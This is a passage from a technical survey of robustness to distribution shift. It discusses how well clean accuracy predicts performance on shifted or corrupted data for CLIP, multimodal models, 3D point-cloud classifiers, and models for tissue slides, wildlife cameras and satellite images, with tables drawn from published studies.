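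Training CLIP further on labelled examples from a dataset usually raises its accuracy on that dataset. Radford and colleagues left CLIP's image network unchanged and trained a new final layer on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven natural shifts fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. The only clear gain was on ImageNet-V2, which imitates ImageNet most closely. Anyone who chose between the two versions by ImageNet accuracy would get the worse one for drawings and for household objects in unusual positions.

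Training on even a few labelled examples reduced CLIP's robustness advantage. With a new final layer trained on 16 examples per category, CLIP only matched its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and was less robust.

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took networks that Google had trained on 300 million labelled images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, while some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained on ImageNet from scratch never had significant effective robustness. It also rose and then fell when networks trained on ImageNet were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.1 as the shifted test.

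Near the peak, the fine-tuned networks correctly classified about 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong. This violates the nesting condition that Mania and Sra used to explain the line, and it fits their suspicion that CLIP was off the line because its errors differed from those of other models. The peak was higher for networks pre-trained on larger and more varied data.

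The decline in effective robustness doesn't necessarily make a model worse for the user. Andreassen and colleagues found that clean and shifted accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness fell, because shifted accuracy rose less than the trend predicted from the gain in clean accuracy. Stopping training when effective robustness peaked would have meant lower accuracy on both test sets. They tried several ways to keep high effective robustness at high clean accuracy, and none worked.

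A later method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the original and the fine-tuned network. When Shi and colleagues applied it to CLIP models trained on LAION, effective robustness with both reference sets averaged 4.7 points, compared with 2.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. They don't draw a firm conclusion because it is unclear what counts as the training data of an averaged network.

More recent studies have tested fine-tuned models on data that CLIP's training probably covered less well. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets and scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet. Fine-tuning helped less, or hurt more, on datasets further from ImageNet (correlation −0.76). The score averages how unusual the images are and how unfamiliar the category names are. The correlation was −0.61 for the names alone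 and −0.10 for the images alone, so new categories seem to have mattered more than new kinds of image.

Since retraining CLIP without certain images takes a lot of compute, Son and colleagues also tried to make it forget them. They trained it not to distinguish images in DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and paintings, from random noise, while still training it on ordinary captioned images. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that had only the ordinary training. On ImageNet-Sketch, it fell only from 31.5% to 30.7%. The model seems to have lost accuracy on DomainNet's particular images rather than on drawings in general, so this method is a poor substitute for training a model without drawings.

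In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how well CLIP matched each test image with its correct label before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on several styles of image and tested it on a style left out of the fine-tuning. Accuracy was nearly perfect on images with a close initial match and could be almost zero on images with a poor one. The initial match predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M did.

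They used this measure to divide five popular datasets into images that CLIP had learned well and those it had not. All the fine-tuning methods they tested did poorly on the second group, and the newest were no better there than older ones. Some of this is due to the selection, because images that confuse CLIP at the start are likely to be hard or wrongly labelled. Still, the results suggest that recent progress on these datasets has come mainly from images that CLIP could already recognise.

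### General multimodal models

General multimodal models, such as those behind chatbots, accept images and answer in free text. Kisel and colleagues tested five of them on ImageNet photographs from 625 categories. GPT-4o scored 76.4% and Qwen3-VL 68.7% on the original labels, compared with 90.1% for the specialised classifier EVA-02. GPT-4o scored 82.4% on the corrected labels, which nearly halved the gap between it and EVA-02.

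ImageNet is an in-distribution test for EVA-02 in the same sense as in the study by Shi and colleagues. InternVL3.5 trails EVA-02 by 26 points on the original labels, but on the 1,894 photographs whose only correct label contradicts the original one, it got 39.0% right and EVA-02 got 26.8%.

Multimodal models' scores also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o picked the original label 99.6% of the time from four options when the wrong ones were chosen at random. It scored 90.7% when the wrong options were ones that EVA-02 often confuses with the right answer, and 74.7% when the options were all 1,000 categories. Models also gave answers that weren't on the list, from 0.9% of the time for InternVL3.5 to 26.8% for LLaVA-OneVision. When Kisel and colleagues replaced these answers with the listed category closest in meaning, LLaVA-OneVision's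 score rose from 43.4% to 52.7%. When they let the model answer freely and then matched its answer to a category, its score was 62.0%. Published ImageNet scores for multimodal models are therefore comparable only if the researchers asked the question in the same way.

Kisel and colleagues used only ImageNet photographs, so their results don't show whether these models fall above or below the trend for shifted data. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do considerably better.

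Test images may also have leaked into the training data of such models. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) describes the concern that private training collections contain benchmark items and so inflate scores. The researchers deliberately trained open models on test items, then tried to detect the contamination by altering the items' content. Their method consistently identified the contaminated models, while earlier methods failed or gave inconsistent results.

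When training data is open, researchers can search it directly for test images, but they still have to interpret the matches. *FineVision* (2025) compared the images in its training collection with those in 66 public test sets and measured how removing close matches affected the trained models. The released collection still contains the matches, because a similar image doesn't prove that a test item has leaked.

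## Corruption tests of 3D object recognition

In 3D object recognition, clean scores on ModelNet40, the usual benchmark, are crowded and are also a weak guide to accuracy on corrupted data.

### What ModelNet40 scores measure

*Let Images Give You More* (2022) lists ModelNet40 accuracies of 92.9% for the networks DGCNN and RSCNN, 93.4% for PointNet++, 93.7% for Point Transformer and 93.9% for SimpleView. These accuracies span one percentage point, little more than sampling error can produce. The paper doesn't use PointMLP as a baseline because that network's highest result does not reproduce reliably.

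Goyal, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Shape Classification with a Simple and Effective Baseline*, tested how much of the apparent progress came from better architectures. They kept each architecture fixed and varied the rest of the procedure, including the training data, loss function and scoring method. PointNet++ scored 90.0% with its original procedure and 93.3% with RSCNN's. That 3.3-point gain equals three quarters of the published rise from PointNet (89.2%) to RSCNN (93.6%).

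Some of these practices raise the score without improving the network. The reported scores for DGCNN and RSCNN are the best results from tests run after every pass through the training data. For RSCNN, the network's answers were also averaged over randomly scaled copies of each test object, and the reported score is the best of 300 such runs. The table shows how three changes affected the accuracy of four architectures, in percentage points.

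| Change | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | RSCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the best test result instead of the final one | +0.7 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Stop rotating and jittering the training objects | +0.1 | +2.3 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Use a smoothed loss function | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

With the best training settings and no use of the test set, PointNet++ reached 92.7%, ahead of the newer DGCNN (91.9%) and RSCNN (91.7%). PointNet, which is older than all three, reached 89.2%. SimpleView, a simple baseline that Goyal and colleagues built, reached 93.0%.

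The second row of the table also matters for robustness. All ModelNet40 objects stand upright and face the same way, so training on rotated copies prepares a network for rotations that the clean test never contains. Later developers dropped this training because it lowered the clean score. They probably also lost some protection against rotated and noisy objects, which the clean test doesn't measure.

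Some of the remaining errors come from overlapping categories. *PointManifold* (2020) reports that all three methods it compared labelled more than half of the flower pots as plants, and that some objects in the two categories are nearly identical. *ExpPoint-MAE* (2023) reports that flower pots are confused with both plants and vases, since many pots are shaped like vases. In *VERAM* (2018), a network misclassified 24 of the 86 night stands, 15 of them as dressers. Those 15 objects account for 0.6 points of accuracy, which is more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other. A network that classifies more of them correctly may have learned how the dataset's creators named furniture rather than how to recognise shapes better.

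### Two corrupted versions of ModelNet40

Sun and colleagues sorted the 15 corruptions in ModelNet40-C into three groups of five. Density corruptions hide parts of the object or change how close together the points are. Noise corruptions displace points or add stray ones. Transformation corruptions rotate the object by up to 15°, shear it or bend it. The researchers trained six architectures in the same way and averaged their errors over all the corruptions.

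Ren and colleagues used seven simpler operations for ModelNet-C. For example, depending on the severity, they deleted 25% to 75% of the points, or added 10 to 50 stray points to the original 1,024. They also rotated objects around each axis, by up to 6° at the lowest severity and up to 30° at the highest. They tested nine existing architectures, mostly using networks that other researchers had trained. ModelNet-C later became part of PointCloud-C, which also tests whether networks can label the parts of an object.

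The table gives accuracy in both studies, with ranks in brackets.

| Architecture | Clean, first study | ModelNet-C | Clean, second study | ModelNet40-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleView | 93.9% (1) | 75.7% (5) | 93.9% (1) | 72.8% (5) |
| CurveNet | 93.8% (2) | 77.9% (3) | – | – |
| PAConv | 93.6% (3) | 73.0% (8) | – | – |
| GDANet | 93.4% (4) | 78.9% (1) | – | – |
| PointNet++ | 93.0% (5=) | 75.1% (6) | 93.0% (2) | 76.4% (1) |
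| PCT | 93.0% (5=) | 78.1% (2) | 92.9% (3) | 74.5% (2) |
| DGCNN | 92.6% (7) | 76.4% (4) | 92.6% (4) | 74.1% (3) |
| RSCNN | 92.3% (8) | 73.9% (7) | 92.3% (5) | 73.8% (4) |
| PointNet | 90.7% (9) | 65.8% (9) | 90.7% (6) | 71.7% (6) |

The rank correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy is 0.38 on ModelNet-C and 0.43 on ModelNet40-C. Most of this agreement is due to PointNet, which ranks last in every column. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.12 and exactly 0. PAConv changes rank the most, falling from third to eighth. SimpleView has the highest clean accuracy in both studies but ranks fifth in both corruption tests. With so few architectures, none of the four correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero.

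The ranking on corrupted data also depends on which corruptions the average includes. On ModelNet40-C, PointNet misclassifies 93.6% of objects when stray background points are added. If we average over only the other 14 corruptions, PointNet moves from last place to second, and the rank correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy falls from 0.43 to about −0.1.

The rankings from the two corruption tests don't match closely either, so no clean test could predict both well. Across the six architectures in both tests, the rank correlation is 0.54, or 0.2 without PointNet. PointNet++ ranks first of the six on ModelNet40-C but fourth on ModelNet-C.

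### Ten architectures under one recipe

Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027) compare a wider range of designs in a newer study, *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* They trained ten architectures with the same settings for 80 passes through the data. They chose which version of each network to test by its accuracy on a held-out part of the training data, not on the test set.

Five of the architectures are standard. Another three are rotation-invariant, meaning that their output stays the same when the object turns. The other two use "vector neurons" (VN), whose internal features turn with the object, but their final output is also rotation-invariant. The table shows each architecture's accuracy on ten ModelNet40 categories, both on clean data and averaged over the corruptions of ModelNet40-C.

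| Architecture | Type | Clean | Rank | Corrupted | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | Standard | 93.4% | 1 | 80.6% | 1 |
| Point Transformer | Standard | 93.1% | 2 | 77.8% | 2 |
| PointMLP | Standard | 92.3% | 3 | 76.2% | 4 |
| RIConv | Rotation-invariant | 91.0% | 4 | 73.2% | 6 |
| RIConv++ | Rotation-invariant | 90.1% | 5 | 77.5% | 3 |
| PointNet | Standard | 89.9% | 6 | 66.3% | 8 |
| RISurConv | Rotation-invariant | 89.2% | 7 | 69.1% | 7 |
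| PointNet++ | Standard | 89.0% | 8 | 75.6% | 5 |
| VN-PointNet | Vector neurons | 87.7% | 9 | 60.1% | 10 |
| VN-DGCNN | Vector neurons | 87.4% | 10 | 64.6% | 9 |

Across all ten architectures, the rank correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy is about 0.85 (1 − 6 × 24 ÷ 990, where 24 is the sum of the squared differences in rank). Someone choosing among them by clean accuracy would pick the best one for corrupted data and avoid the worst two.

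But among the five architectures with clean accuracies from 89% to 91%, the correlation is 0.10 (the squared differences add up to 18, and 1 − 6 × 18 ÷ 120 = 0.10). Their accuracies on corrupted data range from 66.3% to 77.5%. RIConv++ and PointNet have nearly the same clean accuracy, 90.1% and 89.9%, but differ by 11.2 points on corrupted data. The 95% intervals for their corrupted accuracies, 76.1–78.7% and 64.6–68.0%, are far apart, so sampling of the test objects can't explain the gap.

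The ordinary correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy falls from 0.81 over all ten networks to 0.09 over the middle five. Part of this fall comes from range restriction, because the clean scores of the middle five have only 38% of the full spread. That alone would reduce the correlation to about 0.47. The rest of the fall could easily be chance, since a correlation among five models is very imprecise. But the width of the scatter doesn't depend on the correlation. PointNet++ is about 7 points above the line fitted to all ten networks and PointNet is about 5 points below it, and measuring clean accuracy more precisely would not remove these differences.

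The figures in the table come from a single training run per architecture. Chowdhury and colleagues trained each architecture three times, and their averages give rank correlations of 0.77 for all ten and 0.30 for the same five. PointNet's clean accuracy was 89.9% in the first run but averaged 92.8%. With the averages, it would rank third on clean data and seventh on corrupted data. The five architectures therefore differ more in average clean accuracy than they did in the first run.

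The gap between models' clean scores also depends on which categories are tested. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained two of the architectures on ten other, harder categories. PointNet++ scored 71.7% on clean objects and 58.8% on corrupted ones, and RIConv++ scored 81.9% and 70.0%. Their clean scores were 10.2 points apart, compared with 1.1 points on the original categories, and the model with the higher clean score also did better on corrupted objects.

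### Why similar clean scores hide different weaknesses

An intact, upright object can be recognised from many different cues, so architectures that process points in very different ways can reach the same clean accuracy. Each corruption damages some of these cues more than others. The results of Ren and colleagues show how uneven the effects are:

| Architecture | Clean | Jitter | Points missing throughout | Parts missing | Stray points | Rotation |
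|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.7% | 79.7% | 87.6% | 77.8% | 12.1% | 59.1% |
| PointNet++ | 93.0% | 62.8% | 84.1% | 62.7% | 81.9% | 69.8% |
| DGCNN | 92.6% | 68.4% | 75.2% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| PAConv | 93.6% | 53.7% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 79.2% |
| PCT | 93.0% | 72.5% | 86.9% | 79.3% | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| SimpleView | 93.9% | 77.4% | 69.2% | 71.9% | 71.0% | 71.7% |

PointNet computes features for each point separately and then keeps only the highest value of each feature across the cloud. Deleting points does little harm as long as similar points remain to supply these maxima. But a stray point in an otherwise empty region can supply the maximum for many features. That is why 10 to 50 stray points among more than a thousand cut PointNet's accuracy from 90.7% to 12.1%.

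PointNet++ and DGCNN differ by only 0.4 percentage points in clean accuracy, but DGCNN is 16.6 percentage points ahead when parts of the object are missing, and PointNet++ is 11.4 percentage points ahead when there are stray points. These gaps arise from how the models choose which neighbours to combine with each point. PointNet++ takes the points within a fixed radius, while DGCNN takes a fixed number of the nearest points, however far away they are. If part of a chair is missing, the points around the hole have few neighbours within the radius, but DGCNN can still find replacements farther away. A stray point rarely falls within the radius around a point on the object, so PointNet++ rarely includes it as a neighbour.

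PAConv adjusts its weights to the positions of the points, so noise distorts both the data and the weights. Its accuracy therefore falls to 53.7% under jitter. RSCNN, which also adjusts its weights, reaches only 63.0%.

SimpleView projects the points onto six depth images and classifies those with an image network. A slightly displaced point lands in the same pixel or one nearby, so jitter reduces accuracy only a little. But when most of the points are missing, the images are nearly empty. PCT uses self-attention, which relates distant parts of the object to each other, and Ren and colleagues suspect this helps it classify objects with missing points.

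These explanations are only partly tested, because they come from comparing finished architectures that differ in several ways. Ren and colleagues did use their conclusions to design a new network, RPC, which had the lowest mean corruption error (mCE) of the ten architectures on ModelNet-C, at 0.863, compared with 1 for the reference model, DGCNN.

Making a network robust to rotation can make it more sensitive to noise. A standard network trained on upright objects can use the absolute position of each point, such as the height of a table top, but this cue becomes misleading when the object tilts. Rotation-invariant networks instead describe points by distances and angles relative to axes that they estimate from the surrounding surface. The axes turn with the object, so these measurements stay the same when it rotates. However, noise in a small patch of surface can tilt the estimated axes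 and change all the measurements that depend on them.

Chowdhury and colleagues measured this trade-off by how much a network's internal description of an object changes between a mild and a severe version of a perturbation. They call this change "drift" and calculate it as the drop in cosine similarity to the description of the clean object. Turning ModelNet40 objects about the vertical axis caused almost no drift in RIConv++, but a drift of 0.259 in PointNet. Under noise, RIConv++ had the largest drift of all ten networks (0.537), while PointNet's was 0.143. RIConv++ also lost 62 percentage points of accuracy between the mildest and the heaviest noise.

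The rotation-invariant networks were among the most sensitive to noise in four of the five data collections, which included computer-designed objects, product scans and scans of real rooms. The exception was S3DIS, a collection of building scans, where PointNet++ was the most sensitive. Networks with vector neurons were also stable under rotation but sensitive to noise. Ren and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a vector-neuron network, which made 57% fewer errors than DGCNN on rotated objects but 60% more under jitter and 88% more when points were missing from all over the object.

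The average score on ModelNet40-C largely hides this trade-off. The benchmark's Gaussian noise is mild, and the ten networks of Chowdhury and colleagues still averaged 88.3% accuracy under it. RIConv++ can therefore rank third on the benchmark even though it is the most sensitive to heavy noise. Someone choosing a network for a very noisy scanner would need results for that type and strength of noise.

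### Training on altered objects

Changing the training data can alter accuracy on corrupted data more than changing the architecture does, while barely changing clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues retrained their six architectures with PointCutMix-R, which merges randomly chosen points from two objects into one point cloud.

| Architecture | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PointCutMix-R | Corrupted, ordinary training | Corrupted, PointCutMix-R |
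|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 93.0% | 92.9% | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| PCT | 92.9% | 92.8% | 74.5% | 83.7% |
| DGCNN | 92.6% | 92.6% | 74.1% | 82.7% |
| RSCNN | 92.3% | 92.4% | 73.8% | 82.1% |
| SimpleView | 93.9% | 92.1% | 72.8% | 80.3% |
| PointNet | 90.7% | 90.6% | 71.7% | 78.2% |

DGCNN's clean accuracy stayed at 92.6% while its corrupted accuracy rose by 8.6 points, so clean accuracy doesn't distinguish the two versions of the model. That gain is larger than the 4.7-point gap between the best and worst architectures on corrupted data under ordinary training. The ranking also changed, with PointNet++ falling from first to fourth.

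Each method helped most with the corruptions that resemble it. PointCutMix-R, in which the points of one object act as noise on the other, gave the lowest average error on noise corruptions. PointMixup, which gradually moves the points of one object towards those of another, worked best against bending and rotation. RSMix, which joins separate pieces of two objects, worked best against changes in density.

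Ren and colleagues obtained even larger gains with WOLFMix, which bends objects and then mixes them. DGCNN's accuracy on ModelNet-C rose from 76.4% to 87.1%, while its clean accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. WOLFMix also narrowed the differences between DGCNN, PCT, GDANet and RPC, which all scored between 86.5% and 87.3% on corrupted data. RPC was the best of the four under ordinary training but the worst with WOLFMix, less than a point behind the best. PointNet gained 8.5 points but stayed far behind at 74.3%.

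Chowdhury and colleagues trained their networks to give similar internal descriptions of an object and three altered copies: one rotated, one noisy and one partly hidden. They minimised

classification loss + 0.5 × (sum of 1 − similarity to each altered copy),

where similarity is the cosine similarity between the descriptions of the original and the copy. Averaged over the ten architectures, accuracy rose by 13.4 points on the corruption that imitates a laser scanner's partial view and by 10.5 points on ordinary occlusion. Both resemble the partly hidden copies. Stray background points, which resemble none of the copies, remained the hardest corruption, and accuracy on them fell from 29.9% to 28.5%.

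Training on corrupted copies did little for accuracy on a matching corruption unless the networks had been doing badly on it. Accuracy under Gaussian noise was already 88.3%, so training on noisy copies added only 1.3 points. Impulse noise, which moves a small share of the points a large distance, was the one partial exception to the rule that gains require a match. Accuracy under it rose by 5.8 points. Chowdhury and colleagues classed it as unlike their training copies, though it is arguably related to the noisy ones.

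To test whether the similarity term caused the gains, they also trained the networks on the altered copies without it. Accuracy rose by 17.0 points on the scanner corruption and 12.3 on occlusion, so the gains came from the copies. But accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points on rotated, sheared and bent objects, and the similarity term had mostly prevented these losses.

This training changed the ranking on corrupted data. DGCNN fell from first to fifth, and RIConv++ and PointMLP tied for first with 82.3%. When results were averaged over three runs, PointNet++ had the highest accuracy on corrupted data of the ten retrained networks, also 82.3%, although it ranked seventh on clean objects. RISurConv failed to train properly in all three runs, and its average clean accuracy fell to 72.4%.

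Training a network to handle every orientation can greatly reduce its clean accuracy. When Chowdhury and colleagues widened the range of rotations in training, DGCNN's accuracy on upright objects fell from 95.0% to 84.7%. PointMLP came closest to matching RIConv++, trailing it by an average of 3.7 points over all angles. Someone scanning objects that lie at odd angles might well want this training despite the lower score on an upright test set.

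### Real scans

Ren and colleagues also evaluated their models on real scans, using a version of ScanObjectNN with leftover background and badly placed object boundaries. Accuracy there was strongly correlated with mCE on ModelNet-C but had almost no relation to clean accuracy on ModelNet40. This suggests that, at least for this small group of models, results on artificial corruptions predict accuracy on real scans better than clean accuracy does.

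Clean accuracy on real scans doesn't predict accuracy on computer-designed objects well either. Goyal and colleagues combined their results for SimpleView with those of Uy and colleagues for six other networks. Trained on ScanObjectNN, the seven networks scored 63.0% to 79.5% on new scans and 46.6% to 57.9% on ModelNet40 objects. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.32. PointCNN fell from second on scans to fifth on ModelNet40, while 3DmFV rose from last to third. The clean scores span 16.5 points, so a narrow range can't explain the weak correlation. Some of the disagreement may arise because ModelNet40 has only 11 of ScanObjectNN's 15 categories.

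Two corrupted versions of ScanObjectNN share the name ScanObjectNN-C, and their scores are not comparable. *Sample-adaptive Augmentation for Point Cloud Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2023) applies the seven corruptions of ModelNet-C. *3D Test-time Adaptation via Graph Spectral Driven Point Shift* (2025) uses a version with 581 test objects and the 15 corruptions of ModelNet40-C. With 581 objects, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about ±3 points, which is wider than on ModelNet40.

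Some weaknesses seen on computer-designed objects recur on scans. In *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2024), which uses the version with seven corruptions, PointNet makes fewer errors than DGCNN under jitter and when points are missing from all over the object, but twice as many when the corruption adds clusters of points. Other differences are smaller on scans. With scattered stray points, PointNet++ makes 39% fewer errors than DGCNN on ModelNet-C but only 5% fewer on scans. This may be because the training scans already contain background points, so DGCNN has learned to deal with them.

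Li, Ma and Yin (2026), in *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification*, provide both clean and corrupted results on ScanObjectNN for a newer set of models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE, ScanObjectNN-C |
|---|---|---|
| PointNeXt | 87.3% | 0.921 |
| PointNet++ | 86.2% | 0.969 |
| ULIP-2 | 86.2% | 0.777 |
| Uni3D-B | 85.8% | 0.801 |
| Point-MAE | 84.3% | 0.895 |
| Point-BERT | 83.4% | 0.931 |
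| RPC | 74.7% | 1.326 |

PointNet++ and ULIP-2 have the same clean accuracy, but ULIP-2 has a much lower mCE. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness is 0.41 for the seven models and 0.06 without RPC. RPC, which Ren and colleagues designed for robustness, is the worst of the seven on both measures. Training settings may partly explain this, but a low mCE on computer-designed objects doesn't guarantee a low one on scans.

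### Large pre-trained 3D models

The last four models before RPC in the table above had learned from other data before Li and colleagues fine-tuned them. Point-BERT and Point-MAE had learned to fill in hidden parts of point clouds. ULIP-2 and Uni3D had learned to match 3D shapes with images and text, much as CLIP matches images with captions. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned all four on ModelNet40:

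| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE, ModelNet-C | Accuracy, ModelNet40-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni3D-B | 92.9% | 0.746 | 81.1% |
| Point-MAE | 92.6% | 0.983 | 76.1% |
| Point-BERT | 92.2% | 1.098 | 73.5% |
| ULIP-2 | 92.1% | 0.863 | 75.9% |

Clean accuracy still barely separates the pre-trained models, whose four scores are within 0.8 points of each other and all below SimpleView's. On ModelNet40-C, only Uni3D-B is clearly more robust than older networks. Point-MAE and ULIP-2 do slightly worse than the 2017 network PointNet++, which scored 76.4%.

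ULIP-2's average conceals a weakness to jitter. Under jitter, it makes 78% more errors than DGCNN, although it makes fewer under each of the other six corruptions in ModelNet-C. *Adapting Point Cloud Analysis via Multimodal Bayesian Distribution Learning* (2026) shows the same weakness when it compares ULIP-2 with the original ULIP at the second of five severities. ULIP-2 is more accurate on clean objects (71.2% to 56.2%) and under the other six corruptions, but it is less accurate under jitter (21.8% to 44.1%), so even a 15-point lead on clean objects doesn't guarantee better results under every corruption.

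Fine-tuning can also weaken robustness that a model gained in pre-training. When Li and colleagues tested Point-MAE every 50 passes through the training data, its robustness improved at first and later declined. Their alternative leaves the pre-trained network unchanged and trains small added parts. It also discards the points that supply the most feature maxima, because *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing* (2023) showed that these points are often stray. PointNet is so vulnerable to background points because stray points can supply many of its feature maxima.

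On ModelNet-C, the method lowered the mCE of all four models, and ULIP-2's fell from 0.863 to 0.530 while its clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points. On real scans, it helped only ULIP-2 and Uni3D-B, while Point-MAE's mCE rose from 0.895 to 1.014 and its clean accuracy fell from 84.3% to 77.6%. Someone who tested Point-MAE only on computer-designed objects would have had reason to adopt a change that made it worse on scans.

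Other researchers adapt a model while it is in use, without labels. *Adapt-As-You-Walk Through the Clouds* (2025) compares such methods on Uni3D-Large, a bigger version of Uni3D. One of them, Point-Cache, averages 66.7% accuracy on ModelNet40-C and 57.7% on a corrupted version of ShapeNet, another collection of computer-designed objects. But its accuracy is below 4% on two of the 15 ShapeNet corruptions.

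## Data from new hospitals, camera sites and roads

Some researchers test models on natural shifts in the places where people use them, such as hospitals, wildlife camera sites and roads. Many of these studies report only how much accuracy falls at a new site, which doesn't show whether clean accuracy still ranks the models correctly. For example, three models might score 90%, 85% and 80% at the old site. If they score 60%, 55% and 50% at the new one, each has lost 30 points, but their order is unchanged. If they instead score 80%, 82% and 84%, the average loss is only 3 points, but their order is reversed.

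### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17 is the tissue dataset on which Teney and colleagues found trade-offs. A model decides whether the centre of a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Miller and colleagues trained models on 302,436 patches from three hospitals. The clean test had 33,560 other patches from the same slides, and the shifted test had 85,054 patches from a hospital that stained and imaged its tissue differently.

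Models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is the chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. The researchers tried several changes to find out where this spread came from:

| Models compared | R² |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.40 |
| The same, averaged over ten random seeds | 0.39 |
| Averaged, with training stopped early by accuracy on other shifted data | 0.46 |
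| Averaged, with training stopped early by clean accuracy | 0.77 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.05 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet, averaged over ten seeds | 0.14 |
| Trained on patches with altered colours | 0.77 |
| Trained on patches with altered colours, averaged over ten seeds | 0.95 |

Averaging over ten random seeds left R² unchanged, so seeds alone don't explain the spread. Pre-training on ImageNet didn't raise R² either. Altering the colours of the training patches to imitate the differences between hospitals raised it the most, and also raised average accuracy at the new hospital. The likely reason is that the original models differed in how much they relied on colour, which didn't show on the clean test because its patches had familiar colours.

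All the models trained on altered colours had fairly high clean accuracy, so the linear fit might not hold for weaker models. But an R² of 0.95 is high for such a narrow range of clean accuracy.

Stopping training early, based on clean accuracy, also made the relation much closer. Miller and colleagues left the reason open, but the result fits what Teney and colleagues found: longer training on this dataset tended to raise clean accuracy while lowering accuracy at the new hospital.

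Some of the spread on Camelyon17 may also come from the small number of slides rather than from the new hospital in general. If the 85,054 patches were independent, each model's score would have a margin of error of at most 0.3 points. But they come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide share the same tissue and stain. Miller and colleagues imitated this repetition on CIFAR-10 by building test sets of 10,000 pictures from distorted copies of a few photographs of aeroplanes and cats. Clean and shifted accuracy were only loosely related with one or two photographs per category, but R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of photographs grew. Repetitive training data weakened the relationship much less, with an R² of 0.89 for only two photographs per category.

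The result also depends on the models and the hospital tested. Salaudeen and colleagues tested a different set of models on two held-out hospitals in the same collection, and found correlations equivalent to an R² of 0.98 at one and 0.64 at the other.

### Wildlife cameras and satellites

In iWildCam, a model identifies the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, choosing among 182 labels that include "no animal". Miller and colleagues trained models on photographs from 243 cameras and tested them on 8,154 other photographs from those cameras and 42,791 photographs from 48 new cameras. They scored the models by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for all species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. A species' F1 score combines the share of its photographs that the model labels correctly with the share of the model's predictions of that species that are correct.

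Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted data much better here than on Camelyon17. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet did better at both old and new cameras than networks trained from scratch, but the two groups followed different lines, so one can't use a single line to compare networks from different groups. Miller and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet's photographs, which were taken from many angles, helps networks cope with new camera positions.

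The looser fit for networks trained from scratch may be mostly due to measurement error, because many species have ten or fewer test photographs. When one training setting was held fixed, every network except AlexNet was within its margin of error of the fitted line.

The choice of clean test photographs also affected the result. An earlier version of iWildCam divided each camera's photographs at random between training and clean testing. These cameras take pictures in bursts, so almost identical photographs of the same animal ended up in both sets. The current version separates the photographs by date. On the earlier version, the relation between clean and shifted scores was much weaker, and the pre-trained networks formed a nearly vertical line. Some training settings also differed, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the main cause was how the photographs were divided.

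So a clean test that resembles the training data too closely can hide differences that matter at a new site. Camelyon17 may also have this problem, because its clean test patches come from the same slides as the training patches.

FMoW, a collection of satellite images, gave the closest fit of the three. Models trained on 76,863 images to classify each one as one of 62 types of building or land use, and the shifted test used 22,108 images from later years. R² was at least 0.98, both for average accuracy and for accuracy in the worst of five regions, which was usually Africa. Fine-tuned ImageNet networks fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch, and CLIP with a new final layer didn't clearly depart from it. Pretraining on photos taken from other angles may help little because satellites always look down from above.

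The ranking of models by clean accuracy therefore stayed almost the same on satellite images, broadly held at new camera sites within each group of networks, and was unreliable at the new hospital. All three are natural shifts from practical applications, so knowing that a shift is natural isn't enough to tell how well clean accuracy will predict accuracy on the shifted data.

### From ImageNet to practical tasks

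Engineers often choose a network by its ImageNet accuracy and then fine-tune it for a different task. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also score higher on such tasks. They extensively tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes. The table shows how ImageNet accuracy relates to the score on each task for networks above 70% on ImageNet.

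| Dataset | Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Recognise melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | Diagnose leaf diseases | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| APTOS | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

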